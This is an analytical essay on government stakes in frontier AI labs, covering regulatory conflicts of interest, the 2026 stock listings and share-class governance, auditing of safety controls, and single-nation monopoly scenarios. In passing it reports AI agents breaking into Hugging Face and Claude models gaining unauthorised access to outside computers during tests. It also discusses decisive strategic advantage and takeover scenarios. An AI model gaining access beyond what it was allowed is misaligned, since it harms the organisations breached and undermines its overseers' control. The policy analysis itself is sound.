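The model assumes a single race with one winner, and teams that can't make binding agreements. Real labs release many AI systems, lose customers when one misbehaves, and can learn from each other's accidents. Nobody has tested the model against data, so it gives a reason why a race could reduce caution but no estimate of how much it does. The model also suggests a milder remedy than a state-run project. If the law set the same minimum safety standard for every team, no team could gain by going below it. Binding oversight tries to set such a minimum, although an American law wouldn't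 bind a Chinese lab.

### Regulator, customer and shareholder

A government that owned part of a lab would also regulate it and buy from it. As a regulator, it should be willing to block a dangerous model. As a customer, it may want that model early and with fewer refusals, and as a shareholder it would lose money by blocking it.

Suppose that blocking a model would prevent expected harm H and cost the public B in lost benefits. A regulator with no other interest would block it if H > B. Now let the state own a fraction a of the company, whose value would fall by V. If officials count that loss as well, they block the model only if

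H > B + a × V

If the decision took 10% off OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, the extra term would be about $4 billion for a 5% stake and $43 billion for half of the company.

Owning shares would also give the state an interest in protecting established labs from competition. If it owned part of OpenAI alone, it would gain whenever a regulator held back Anthropic. Altman's plan for equal contributions from every lab would mostly remove that problem, because customers who left one lab would often go to another in the same fund. But the state would still lose money when a newcomer or a free open-weight model took customers from all of them. A regulator that wanted to protect the fund would therefore have a reason to write the kind of rules that Sacks and R Street worry about.

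Defenders can point out that Washington already takes 21% of corporate profits in tax, a bigger share than 5%, and this isn't taken to mean that it can't regulate companies. This is a good reply on safety, since blocking a model also costs the Treasury tax revenue. It works less well on competition, because the tax applies to newcomers and incumbents alike, so the Treasury has little reason to care which of them earns the profit.

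The American car industry offers limited evidence on whether government ownership weakens regulation. The Treasury owned most of General Motors after its 2009 rescue and sold its last shares in December 2013. Two months later, GM began recalling cars with a faulty ignition switch that could turn off the engine and disable the airbags. The company eventually accepted 124 death claims. Federal safety officials had considered and rejected an investigation in 2010, when the government was the main shareholder, which looks like a conflict of interest. But they had made the same decision in 2007, when the government had no stake in GM. The regulator's failure therefore needs some other explanation, and the case shows how difficult it is to prove that ownership influenced a decision.

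The Commerce Department holds the government's Intel shares, and the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend an AI model. If the Act passed and Commerce also held a stake in OpenAI, the Secretary would be responsible both for the value of the shares and for deciding whether the company could release its products.

The usual remedy is to make the holding passive and put someone else in charge of it. Congress could move the shares to a separate fund, remove their voting rights, and forbid the fund's managers to discuss the companies with regulators. The managers also shouldn't see confidential test results, especially once a lab's shares trade on a stock exchange. Norway's sovereign wealth fund partly follows this approach. The central bank manages the fund, which invests only abroad and can't own more than 10% of the votes in a listed company. But it uses its votes, and it excludes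 some companies on ethical grounds.

Alaska's fund avoids most of the conflict because it collects oil royalties and invests them in many industries around the world. Altman's version would hold shares in the AI companies. It could gradually sell those shares and diversify, but then the public would miss part of the growth the fund was supposed to share. A tax like Amodei's would avoid this trade-off because it would bring in money whichever companies succeeded.

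An independent fund would still leave the state as both regulator and customer. The Pentagon pressured Anthropic without owning any of it, and the Defense and Commerce secretaries both answer to the president. Amodei's proposed protections against political favouritism address that problem more directly than any rule about shares. The fund's managers would also need protection from dismissal, because a president who could replace them at will could use the shares however he liked.

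## What changes when a lab is listed on the stock market

A government that wants shares in a private lab has to negotiate with the lab, or with investors who may need the lab's permission to sell. Once the shares trade on an exchange, anyone with enough money can buy them, and everyone can see how investors value the company. Listing could therefore make the lab easier for officials to influence. It could also help the lab influence officials and resist rules it dislikes, because millions of savers would own a small part of it.

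### The listings of 2026

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company sold 956 million shares at $83 each and its seven founders sold about 23 million of their own, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). These sales raised $81.3 billion, of which about $79 billion went to the company before fees. Anthropic also arranged to sell $26 billion of shares privately to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The total of more than $107 billion made this the largest IPO in history.

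The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. The Paypers (2026) valued the company at $1.3 trillion at the close, or $1.8 trillion including shares it may still have to issue, for example to employees with stock options. Including those shares, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion at the offer price. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reflects the higher prices early in the day.

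Musk's company SpaceX raised $75 billion in June at $135 a share. Musk had already merged xAI into it, so anyone who buys SpaceX shares also buys part of a frontier lab. The shares rose above $200, fell to about $108, and were trading near their original price by 19 November. Most of those swings may have had nothing to do with xAI, since SpaceX also launches rockets and runs a satellite network.

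OpenAI had planned to list in 2026 too. Altman postponed the listing after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI software-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. He told a conference in November that the company would go public "at some point", and The Paypers reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thinks it will be ready in 2027.

### Who has the votes at Anthropic

A prospectus describes to investors how a company is run and what could go wrong. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explain the five classes of shares described in Anthropic's prospectus.

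| Class | Holder | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One per share, adding up to 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon | None on general matters | Yes |
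| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain matters only | No |

Anthropic has only one Class F share, and its voting weight adjusts when the company issues more stock, so new shares can't dilute the founders' control. Each founder has one vote on how to use it. If they can't reach a majority, its votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders, according to the Lebanese news site Libnanews. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, the founders lose the share after a 450-day transition.

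The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate body that holds a single Class T share. Anthropic intends it to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trustees can't dismiss Amodei themselves, but they can replace most of the directors, who can. Ewan Kingston, who teaches business ethics, notes that the Trust's appointees have been a majority of the board only since April 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concludes that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

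Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. They can therefore delay a profitable model on safety grounds, and Anthropic warns investors that it may pass up opportunities for such reasons.

These arrangements limit what a government could get by buying shares. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 10% of Anthropic costs $150 billion. This is about 17 times what Washington paid for its stake in Intel, and nearly twice the value of all the shares in the public offering. The government would have to buy from early investors and employees as well, and would push up the price as it did so. A holder of a fraction x of the Class A shares then has

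voting power = 0.499 × x

on general matters. With 10% of Class A, that is just under 5%. Because Class N shares don't vote, 10% of the whole company could be a larger part of Class A. If Class N made up a third of all shares, the government would own 15% of Class A and have about 7.5% of the votes. Even a buyer of every Class A share would lose to united founders by 50.1% to 49.9%, and would have no say over the majority of the board.

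Studies of state shareholdings suggest that a stake can matter for reasons other than votes. In 2001, China unexpectedly announced that it would sell state-owned shares in listed companies. Charles Calomiris, Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang found that companies with larger state holdings did worse on the market after the announcement, and did better when the government later cancelled the sale. Investors apparently thought that the favours that came with having the state as a shareholder outweighed its interference. Ginka Borisova and colleagues, however, found from bond prices in 43 countries between 1991 and 2010 that lenders generally charged companies more when the government owned part of them, but less during financial crises, when a government might rescue them.

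Neither study shows how the American government would behave as a shareholder in a frontier lab. But if investors expect the government to favour a company that sells it shares, that company gains an advantage over its competitors, so even a stake with hardly any votes could distort the market.

### What officials can do to a listed lab

Listed companies have to publish financial results every quarter and report important events promptly. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees stock markets, can investigate these companies for misleading investors. Officials therefore learn about a listed lab's revenue, contracts and lawsuits without having to ask. They learn less about its models, because the rules cover what matters to investors, and a model's ability to help make a pathogen may not affect revenue until someone uses it.

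Securities enforcement can target a company's leaders. In 2018 the SEC sued Musk over a tweet saying he had secured funding to take his car company, Tesla, private. He gave up the chairmanship for three years under the settlement. An official who disliked a lab could welcome a similar case against its chief executive, and since February 2025 an executive order has required the SEC and other independent agencies to submit significant rules to the White House for review. But fraud law also covers private companies when they sell shares, so the SEC could sue OpenAI too. The Federal Trade Commission is already investigating listed and private labs together.

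Listing also lets officials hurt a company just by threatening it. Economists measure the damage with an event study, which compares a share's movement with the movement they would have expected from the wider market that day:

abnormal return = R − (α + β × R_m)

R is the return on the share, R_m is the return on the market, and α and β describe how the share usually moves relative to the market. Suppose α is zero and β is 1.5, so Anthropic's shares usually move 1.5 times as much as the market. If the market falls 2% on the day of a threat and Anthropic's shares fall 8%, the abnormal return is −8% − (1.5 × −2%) = −5%. At a value of $1.5 trillion, that is a loss of $75 billion, including $7.5 billion for the founders, who together own about 10%. A private lab could suffer the same damage to its prospects, but it might have months to repair relations before new investors valued the company.

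Qi Ge, Alexander Kurov and Marketa Halova Wolfe studied Trump's tweets about particular listed companies, from his election in 2016 to the end of 2017. They found that the tweets moved share prices and increased trading. The effect was stronger before he took office, perhaps because investors later learned that many of his threats came to nothing. If so, a government that often threatens a listed lab without acting will lose some of its power to move the lab's share price.

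Investors have already reacted to politics in valuing Anthropic. In late October prospective buyers valued the company at $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion. The Nasdaq 100 index fell 6.4% on 5 November, two days after the midterm elections, and buyers began to discuss $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion instead. WGCU attributes the fall in technology stocks after the election to fears that the new Congress would crack down, though investors were also worried about the industry's spending and debts. Two weeks later buyers bought the shares at a price that valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion.

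A lab may be easiest to pressure just before it lists, when it needs good news by a certain date. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially filed a draft prospectus. Later that month the Commerce Department restricted worldwide exports of two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic turned them off for all customers to be sure it complied. Its staff went to Washington to argue against the restrictions. Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* observed that the planned listing added to the pressure, because it is hard to sell shares while a key product is off the market. The department later lifted the restrictions. OpenAI is now approaching the same stage, which is relevant to judging its offer of a 5% stake.

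Anthropic told investors that its views on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, 2026). It listed investigations, stricter enforcement than its competitors face, and worse treatment in government purchasing and staff visas (TuttoTech, *Anthropic verso il Nasdaq*, 2026). Such treatment could affect which models it releases and which customers it serves. Risks take up about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages, and the political ones include possible nationalisation (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026).

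Companies tend to list every risk their lawyers can think of, because investors can sue over one that was left out, so these warnings are not forecasts. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports a more informative disclosure, that government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue. Officials who want to hurt the company therefore have to do it mainly through its private customers, as the Pentagon tried to do with its blacklist. By contrast, xAI's owner, SpaceX, told investors that good relations with federal agencies are critical to its business, so the government can use its position as a customer to put pressure on the company.

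### What protects a listed lab

A company with plenty of private money has less reason to accept conditions from the government. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and the November sales added roughly $105 billion before fees. Anthropic's disputed Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million. But most of the $132 billion came from private investors before the listing, so a lab doesn't have to go public to become financially independent of the government.

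Anthropic has also committed nearly $900 billion to computing, and Khaleej Times reports that some of the capacity depends on financing the company does not control. Anthropic will still need the trust of lenders and investors for years, and officials can damage that trust.

Directors' legal duties offer a lab limited protection from government control because they give directors a good excuse to refuse it but seldom require them to. A director can tell a cabinet secretary that giving away control for nothing would harm shareholders. But American courts rarely second-guess an informed decision by directors who have no personal interest in it, and a board could reasonably decide that giving in would harm the company less than being blacklisted.

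Listing makes one kind of lawsuit much easier to bring. Under Delaware law, shareholders who think a public benefit corporation's directors have failed to balance its purposes can sue only if they own at least 2% of it or, if the company is listed, at least $2 million of its shares. Two per cent of Anthropic's issued shares was worth about $26 billion on the first day of trading, so only a few investors could have sued before the listing. An ordinary pension fund now can. If Anthropic dropped a safeguard under official pressure, the fund could argue that the directors had ignored the public benefit, but it would probably lose unless no sensible person would approve the decision.

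Investors can also sue a company that hides bad news if its share price falls after the news comes out. A secret promise to change a model for the government would therefore be riskier for a listed lab than for a private one. The listed lab would be safer disclosing the agreement or not making one.

If the US government seized a lab's shares, the Fifth Amendment would require it to pay the owners "just compensation". *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) begins with a company that has 100 million shares at $2 each. The government takes all of them for $200 million, which gives it control of the company, though the shareholders might still sue for more. By the same simple calculation, Anthropic would cost $1.5 trillion, more than a fifth of what the federal government spends in a year.

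Porcaro suggests that the government might nevertheless get control at a steep discount. It could first depress the price with a blacklist or export restriction. Courts normally disregard a fall in value caused by the planned seizure itself, but they would have trouble separating that fall from the effect of the earlier measure. Or the government could take only the Class F and Class T shares, which control the shareholder votes and the board but carry no right to profits, so a court would have no obvious way to price them. The founders could answer that buyers of companies pay a great deal for control. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic has prepared for part of this danger with rules that would hold directors to the public benefit provisions even if an outsider got the Class T share. The president would still need legal authority for any seizure, as the steel mills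 case showed.

The right to compensation is weakest when a company urgently needs money. In 2008 the government took nearly 80% of the listed insurer AIG in return for an emergency loan. A large shareholder sued, and in 2015 a judge found that the government had exceeded its powers but awarded no damages, because without the loan the shareholders would probably have lost everything. An appeals court rejected the claim entirely in 2017. If a fall in AI investment left Anthropic unable to pay for its computing, a market price and a constitutional right to compensation might not help its shareholders much.

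### Whether shareholders make a lab more powerful

Funds that track a stock index have to buy a company's shares once it joins the index. The analytics firm Intropic estimates that by the end of 2026 these funds will buy up to 30% of the shares Anthropic offered, or about 294 million shares. Those shares would be worth $24 billion at the offer price and make up 1.6% of the company. Spread evenly over 130 million American households, that is less than $190 each. Few people will vote to protect an investment of that size, although the funds will have to buy more as founders and employees sell.

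Even small shareholdings may change people's politics more generally. Markku Kaustia, Samuli Knüpfer and Sami Torstila studied customer-owned Finnish companies whose stock market listings turned many customers into shareholders. In the affected areas, the vote share of right-of-centre parties rose by 1.7 to 3.8 percentage points. Before Israel's 2015 election, Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo randomly chose some of 1,345 likely voters to receive Israeli or Palestinian financial assets to trade. Those who received them became roughly four to six percentage points more likely to vote for parties that favoured the peace process.

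These effects are large for such small holdings, but they concern people's general political outlook. Neither study shows that shareholders defend a particular company against regulation. The Israeli participants also had to make regular trading decisions to earn their rewards, whereas someone whose pension fund holds Anthropic shares may not know it.

Shareholders may also want different things from regulators. Suppose that releasing a risky model would add $10 billion to Anthropic's value but carries a 1% chance of an accident that costs other companies $2 trillion. The expected loss to those companies is $20 billion. An investor who owns only Anthropic shares would favour the release if the company didn't have to pay for the accident. An index fund that owned the whole market would oppose it, because its expected losses elsewhere are twice the gain. Index funds therefore have a better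 reason to want safety rules than founders and employees, whose wealth is mostly in Anthropic, but the funds have few votes to press for them.

Fund managers may simply compare Anthropic with its competitors. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* imagines analysts calling the company slow and too safe after OpenAI releases a stronger chatbot. Amodei promised on the day of the listing that Anthropic would not bend to business or political pressure. The voting structure makes that promise easier to keep, since public shareholders can't outvote the founders. But they can still sell their shares, which would lower the value of employees' shares and make recruiting harder.

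A listing may increase political power most directly by making it far easier for founders and employees to turn their shares into cash. The founders' holdings were worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price. One per cent of that would be about $1.5 billion, 12 times what the anti-regulation committee Leading the Future and its affiliates had raised by the end of 2025. Nothing suggests that the founders plan to spend this much on politics, but their fortune could soon matter more than the roughly $2 million Anthropic spends on lobbying each quarter.

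Share prices also show what investors think political connections are worth. Fisman studied 79 companies on Indonesia's stock exchange between 1995 and 1997, when rumours about President Suharto's health repeatedly pushed the market down. He ranked the companies by how close they were to Suharto's family and compared how far their share prices fell after each rumour. Shares in the closest companies fell the most, and his estimates suggest that political ties may have accounted for up to about a quarter of those companies' value.

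Results from the United States vary with the circumstances. Fisman and colleagues later found that ties to Vice President Dick Cheney were worth about nothing to companies. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues found a large effect in November 2008, during the financial crisis, when news came out that Timothy Geithner would be nominated as Treasury secretary. Financial companies connected to him gained about 6% relative to other financial companies after the first full trading day, and about 12% after ten. The likely reason is that officials in 2008 had much more freedom than usual to choose which companies to help.

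Frontier AI in 2026 looks more like the second case. A few officials have been able to restrict a model's export or cut a lab off from government contractors with little warning, and personal access to them is valuable but not always enough. Anthropic has a former Trump White House official, Chris Liddell, on its board, and the administration was still fighting the company in court just before its listing.

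Connections may matter most if a lab gets into financial trouble. Mara Faccio, Ronald Masulis and John McConnell matched 450 politically connected companies from 35 countries with unconnected companies of similar size in the same country and industry, and followed them from 1997 to 2002. Governments bailed out 11.3% of the connected companies and 4.4% of the others, though the connected companies could still have differed in other ways that made a rescue more likely. A failing Anthropic would have an argument for a bailout even without connections, because Google and Amazon are counting on its computing payments. A private OpenAI could make the same argument, since it depends on contracts rather than a stock listing.

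### Comparing the labs

| Company | First listed | Who has most control |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | November 2026 | Founders on general votes, Trust on most board seats |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | June 2026 | Elon Musk |
| OpenAI | Still private | Nonprofit foundation that appoints the directors |
| Alphabet, owner of Google | 2004 | Larry Page and Sergey Brin |
| Meta | 2012 | Mark Zuckerberg |

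At Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, the founders have shares with ten votes each, which let them outvote other shareholders while owning a minority of the company. Whitehead objects in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future* that this silences public investors. She also criticises Nasdaq's new rule that lets large companies join its main index after 15 trading days, because index funds then have to buy before other investors can bargain for better governance. A founder with a secure majority of votes could resist the government or make a deal that other shareholders would reject.

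Recent cases don't show a consistent link between being listed and complying with the government. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, when it was private. Meta and Alphabet's YouTube, both owned by listed companies, agreed in 2025 to pay $25 million and $24.5 million to settle lawsuits that Trump had brought after they suspended his accounts in 2021. But X, which was private, also reportedly settled a similar case, for about $10 million.

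With so few companies to compare, it is hard to separate the effect of a stock listing from the other differences between them. Google and Meta are older than the other labs and earn most of their money from advertising. They have also faced federal antitrust suits, which give officials leverage unrelated to AI. SpaceX needs government contracts. Anthropic's leaders hold unusual views on regulation, and would probably have quarrelled with this administration whether or not the company was listed.

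Comparing Anthropic before and after its November 2026 listing avoids some of these problems but has its own. The new Congress takes office less than two months after the listing, so either event could explain a change in how Washington treats the company. OpenAI faces the same Congress and could serve as a comparison, but it is preparing to list and may already be behaving like a listed company. Lobbying figures can't isolate the effect of the listing either. William Kerr, William Lincoln and Prachi Mishra found that 92% of listed American companies that lobbied in one year did so again in the next. Anthropic's lobbying was rising before it listed and would probably have kept rising without the listing.

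Researchers can now estimate how much investors expect particular threats to cost a lab. If the full appeals court in Washington agrees to rehear the Pentagon case, an event study of Anthropic's share price could estimate how much investors value removing the blacklist. The study couldn't show whether the threat changed Anthropic's behaviour. That would take evidence such as board minutes, or a policy change that came soon after a warning from officials and had no new technical reason.

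### Auditing safety controls like financial ones

Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, hopes that listings will lead to better oversight. In *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?*, published in The Korea Times, she argues that investors will become a new constituency for AI safety because an accident could wipe out their savings. She proposes rules modelled on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. That act restricts auditors' consulting work and requires managers to assess the controls that keep their accounts accurate. At many listed companies, an outside auditor must check that assessment.

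A safety version could work much the same way. Managers would identify the controls that prevent a serious accident, such as limits on who can copy model weights and barriers that keep an AI agent inside its test environment. They would test the controls, correct any faults and report any important faults that remained. An independent auditor would repeat some of the tests, and a regulator would examine the serious weaknesses.

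Auditing would suit the failures labs have already had. Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers in four incidents during security tests. The Korea Times traces these to misunderstandings between Anthropic and its testing partner, and to badly configured test environments. An auditor can check whether a test environment is cut off from the internet without predicting what the model would do if it got out. This is easier than deciding whether a model is safe, which evaluators still can't do reliably.

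Research on the original law gives some evidence that investors care about weak controls. Hollis Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues found that when companies reported problems with their financial controls, or fixed them, the return that shareholders demanded changed by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. A change of that size would give a frontier lab, which raises money often, a strong incentive to fix weak controls. But the study concerned accounting, where a weak control can directly mislead investors about profits. Investors may care less about a weakness that would mainly harm other people.

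Legislators would have to define a serious weakness by the possible harm to the public, rather than by its importance to an investor, which is the test in securities law. Damage of $1 billion would meet the FRONTIER Act's definition of a catastrophe, yet it is less than 0.07% of Anthropic's value at the offer price. If a safety rule used the investor test, a lab could avoid disclosing a weakness in a control whose failure would kill people but barely affect its share price.

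Cost is a smaller problem for the labs than it was for the companies the original law covered. Peter Iliev compared companies just above and just below $75 million in publicly held shares, the threshold above which companies had to assess their controls. He found that compliance made companies report earnings more cautiously, but it was costly and lowered the market value of small firms. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted smaller companies from the outside audit of their controls, but a frontier lab worth $1 trillion could easily afford that audit.

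A bigger weakness is that a rule attached to stock market listings would apply to Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX but not to OpenAI, which was private when its agents broke into Hugging Face. The rule would also give OpenAI another reason to stay private. Congress could avoid both problems by placing the same duties on every developer above a spending threshold, listed or not, and the FRONTIER Act's annual audits could include them.

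Financial auditors also follow independence rules that the AI industry would find hard to meet. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture plan to invest at least $1 billion each over five years to expand independent AI assessment. Under the SEC's rules, an accounting firm with a direct business partnership like that couldn't audit its partner's accounts. If Congress applied the same standard to safety controls, Accenture could help build the auditing industry but couldn't audit Anthropic.

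## The case that government control would produce a single-nation monopoly

Anthropic's share structure and the courts would make a government takeover slow and expensive, but a determined government could still get control of a frontier lab. People who fear this think it could leave one country alone in command of the most powerful AI. Their argument has five steps:

1. A government gains control of a leading lab.
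2. It favours that lab over its rivals, or merges them into it.
3. The resulting project outruns every other country's.
4. The lead lasts.
5. Whoever holds the lead abuses it, at home or abroad.

If each of the five steps had a 50% chance of happening once the earlier ones had, the chance of all five would be 1 in 32, or about 3%. A conclusion that depends on five plausible steps can therefore be unlikely, though 3% is a high chance for an outcome that might be permanent.

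A private lab could also end up with a monopoly without any takeover. What matters is how much government control adds:

added risk = P(monopoly with control) − P(monopoly without control)

People who expect AI to advance so fast that the first lab to build it wins everything will rate both probabilities as high, and the difference between them may be small. Those who think competition between labs prevents a monopoly will worry most about a merger.

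### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources big enough to let its holder dominate the world. American labs have had the best models for years without gaining such an advantage. Bostrom thought that whether a project gained one would depend mainly on how fast AI improved. If AI went from human level to far beyond it within days or weeks, the leading project would probably finish before anyone else started, but if this took years, several projects would probably get there at about the same time.

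*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of dominance. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could, for example, wreck a rival's power grid and banks with a cyberweapon, but would still have to fear nuclear retaliation. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also escape retaliation, perhaps because its AI could find every missile submarine or run an impenetrable missile defence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that the political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures available to nuclear states. The paper adds that a government might act rashly in a crisis just because it feared losing its deterrent.

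A single nation could hold a monopoly on AI without being able to disarm other countries. It could keep them from matching its models by denying them chips.

### From control of one lab to a single project

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. The labs have since stayed private and separate.

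*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, disputes the view that a single project is inevitable. High training costs, one reason given for inevitability, would not necessarily rule out a second developer. If AGI costs $50 billion to develop and brings in $120 billion, two companies could each develop their own and split the revenue without losing money. Antitrust law also makes mergers harder. The government will want to be involved for security reasons, but it can hire several labs as contractors.

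The US government has encouraged both competition and consolidation in defence. In 1952 it opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore to compete with Los Alamos, although it already controlled the whole programme. But when military budgets fell after the Cold War, the Pentagon encouraged its suppliers to merge, and the number of large aerospace and defence contractors dropped from 51 to five. Frontier labs depend much less on military budgets because most of their revenue comes from private customers, so the government would have to push them harder to merge.

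The case for merging American labs is that they would stop racing each other and be easier to protect from spies. Forethought's researchers accept some of this, but they point out that regulation could also restrain the race, and that competing labs have reasons to publish safety research and look for faults in each other's systems. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them with, but it would also be a more tempting target and so might face earlier and more serious attacks.

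The main drawback of a single project is that it would concentrate power. It wouldn't have to sell its best models to keep up with competitors, so everyone else might only get worse ones. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise to notice if it misbehaved. It would also be closer to the White House, since a president dealing with only one lab can pay more attention to it. A law could require the project to sell access and submit to checks, but Forethought asks what would stop it from ignoring the law once it was powerful enough.

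Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralising is probably bad on balance, though they say they are very uncertain. Their conclusion depends partly on how they weigh the risk of dictatorship against the risk of catastrophe from AI that pursues its own goals. They put the chance of such a catastrophe below 10%. Someone who put it at 50% and thought a merger would reduce it a lot could accept more risk of dictatorship in return.

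### How far China is behind

Since 2023 every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. The lead is real, but it is short for a government that hopes to hold a monopoly.

Other measures make the gap look even smaller. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the best American and Chinese models only 2.7% apart in performance. The United States had produced 50 notable models to China's 30. But a percentage gap on a test is hard to convert into time, because scores bunch together when the questions become too easy.

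Even estimates in months depend on the method. Scores rise in jumps as labs release new models, so an analyst has to compare a Chinese model with the American one just above or below it, or draw smooth lines through both sets of scores. The blogger scaling01 prefers smooth lines in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* because the other two methods overstate or understate the gap. The difference can be large. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones since January 2026 by an average of four months, or eight points on its index. But the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, so eight points is about seven months of progress.

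The choice of tests matters too. The online discussion *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* concerns an evaluation published on NIST's website in May 2026. One participant read the results as a sign that DeepSeek tunes its models for public benchmarks and that they do worse on questions they haven't seen. The same participant offered another reading, that American models did best on tests only the American government can run.

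A country without any frontier lab can download the best open-weight model and run it on its own chips. As long as somebody keeps publishing such models, the four-month figure means that a government that controlled one American lab, or all of them, would monopolize only the last few months of progress.

### What a merger and chip controls could add

The United States has far more computing power than China. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in their dataset and China had 15%. These shares are rough because the data covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's total.

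A simple formula turns a computing advantage into time. Suppose that the leader trains with k times as much computing power as the follower, and that effective computing power grows by a factor of g each year. Effective computing power counts better algorithms as well as more chips. If both sides use their chips equally well, the follower is behind by

L = 12 × ln k / ln g

months. As an illustration, let computing power for training grow fourfold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so that g is 12. A fivefold advantage is then worth about eight months. This is close to Epoch's seven, but partly by luck, because a country's total computing power isn't the same as the amount its best lab spends on one model.

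The formula also supports the best argument that nationalisation would lengthen the lead. If five American labs of equal size pooled their computing power, the combined project could train with five times as much as any one of them had. On the same assumptions, that would add eight months to the lead, doubling it. The gain would happen only once, and in practice it would be smaller because labs use many of their chips to serve customers.

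China could also copy the move by merging five equal labs of its own, which would return the gap to what it was. Forethought thinks an American merger would probably prompt Beijing to speed up and try harder to steal models, and might provoke a blockade of Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made. A merged project would also be more bureaucratic and might produce fewer new ideas. So it isn't clear that government control would increase the American lead.

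Export controls are a more direct way to do it. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Amodei says these controls and similar ones on chip-making machines have contributed a great deal to the American lead, and he wants Congress to tighten them. He does not estimate their effect. Suppose that without the controls China would have had half as much computing power as the United States, instead of a fifth. By the same formula, it would have been a little over three months behind rather than nearly eight, so the controls would have added about 4.4 months to the American lead.

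Nobody knows the true figure for the case without controls. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money, which suggests the controls hurt it. But the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers still took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China that year. The policy has also changed repeatedly. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese buyers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Controls also give China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry, so a policy that widens the gap now could narrow it in ten years.

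### Copying and theft

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude as training material. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports tighter controls, so it has reasons to emphasise the problem.

A government project could stop this kind of copying by keeping its best model off the market. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese labs would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely, which suggests how large the gain could be. Government control could lengthen a lead in this way because, unlike a private lab, a government project doesn't have to sell its models to survive. But taxpayers would have to replace the lost revenue, and other American companies would have to do without the best model while it was withheld.

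Secrecy also makes theft more attractive. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) describe a dilemma for any state that races to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rivals who can steal the results will keep pace, so the state gains nothing by racing, while rivals who can't may feel they have to attack. Strict security also has drawbacks, because top researchers may not want to work under surveillance and a project gathered in one place is easier to bomb.

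They see three ways out of the dilemma, all unpromising. China might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then the United States would have no reason to race. The United States might hide its progress, but a project that needs huge amounts of electricity and thousands of researchers is hard to hide. Or China might think it had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be so close that neither side would have time for safety.

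### Whether AI-run research could make a lead permanent

A seven-month lead might be enough to produce a monopoly if the leader's AI took over AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that is as good as the best humans and works 100 times as fast. Even if the copies made research only ten times faster, they would fit a decade of progress into a year.

Suppose an American project reaches that point seven months before a Chinese one. By the time the Chinese project gets there, the American one has made 70 months of progress at the old pace, or nearly six years. The Chinese project then speeds up too. If it follows the same path, it stays only seven months behind on the calendar, but its AI is always far weaker than the American project's. The lead becomes permanent only if the American project uses those seven months to stop the Chinese one, for example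 by sabotage or force.

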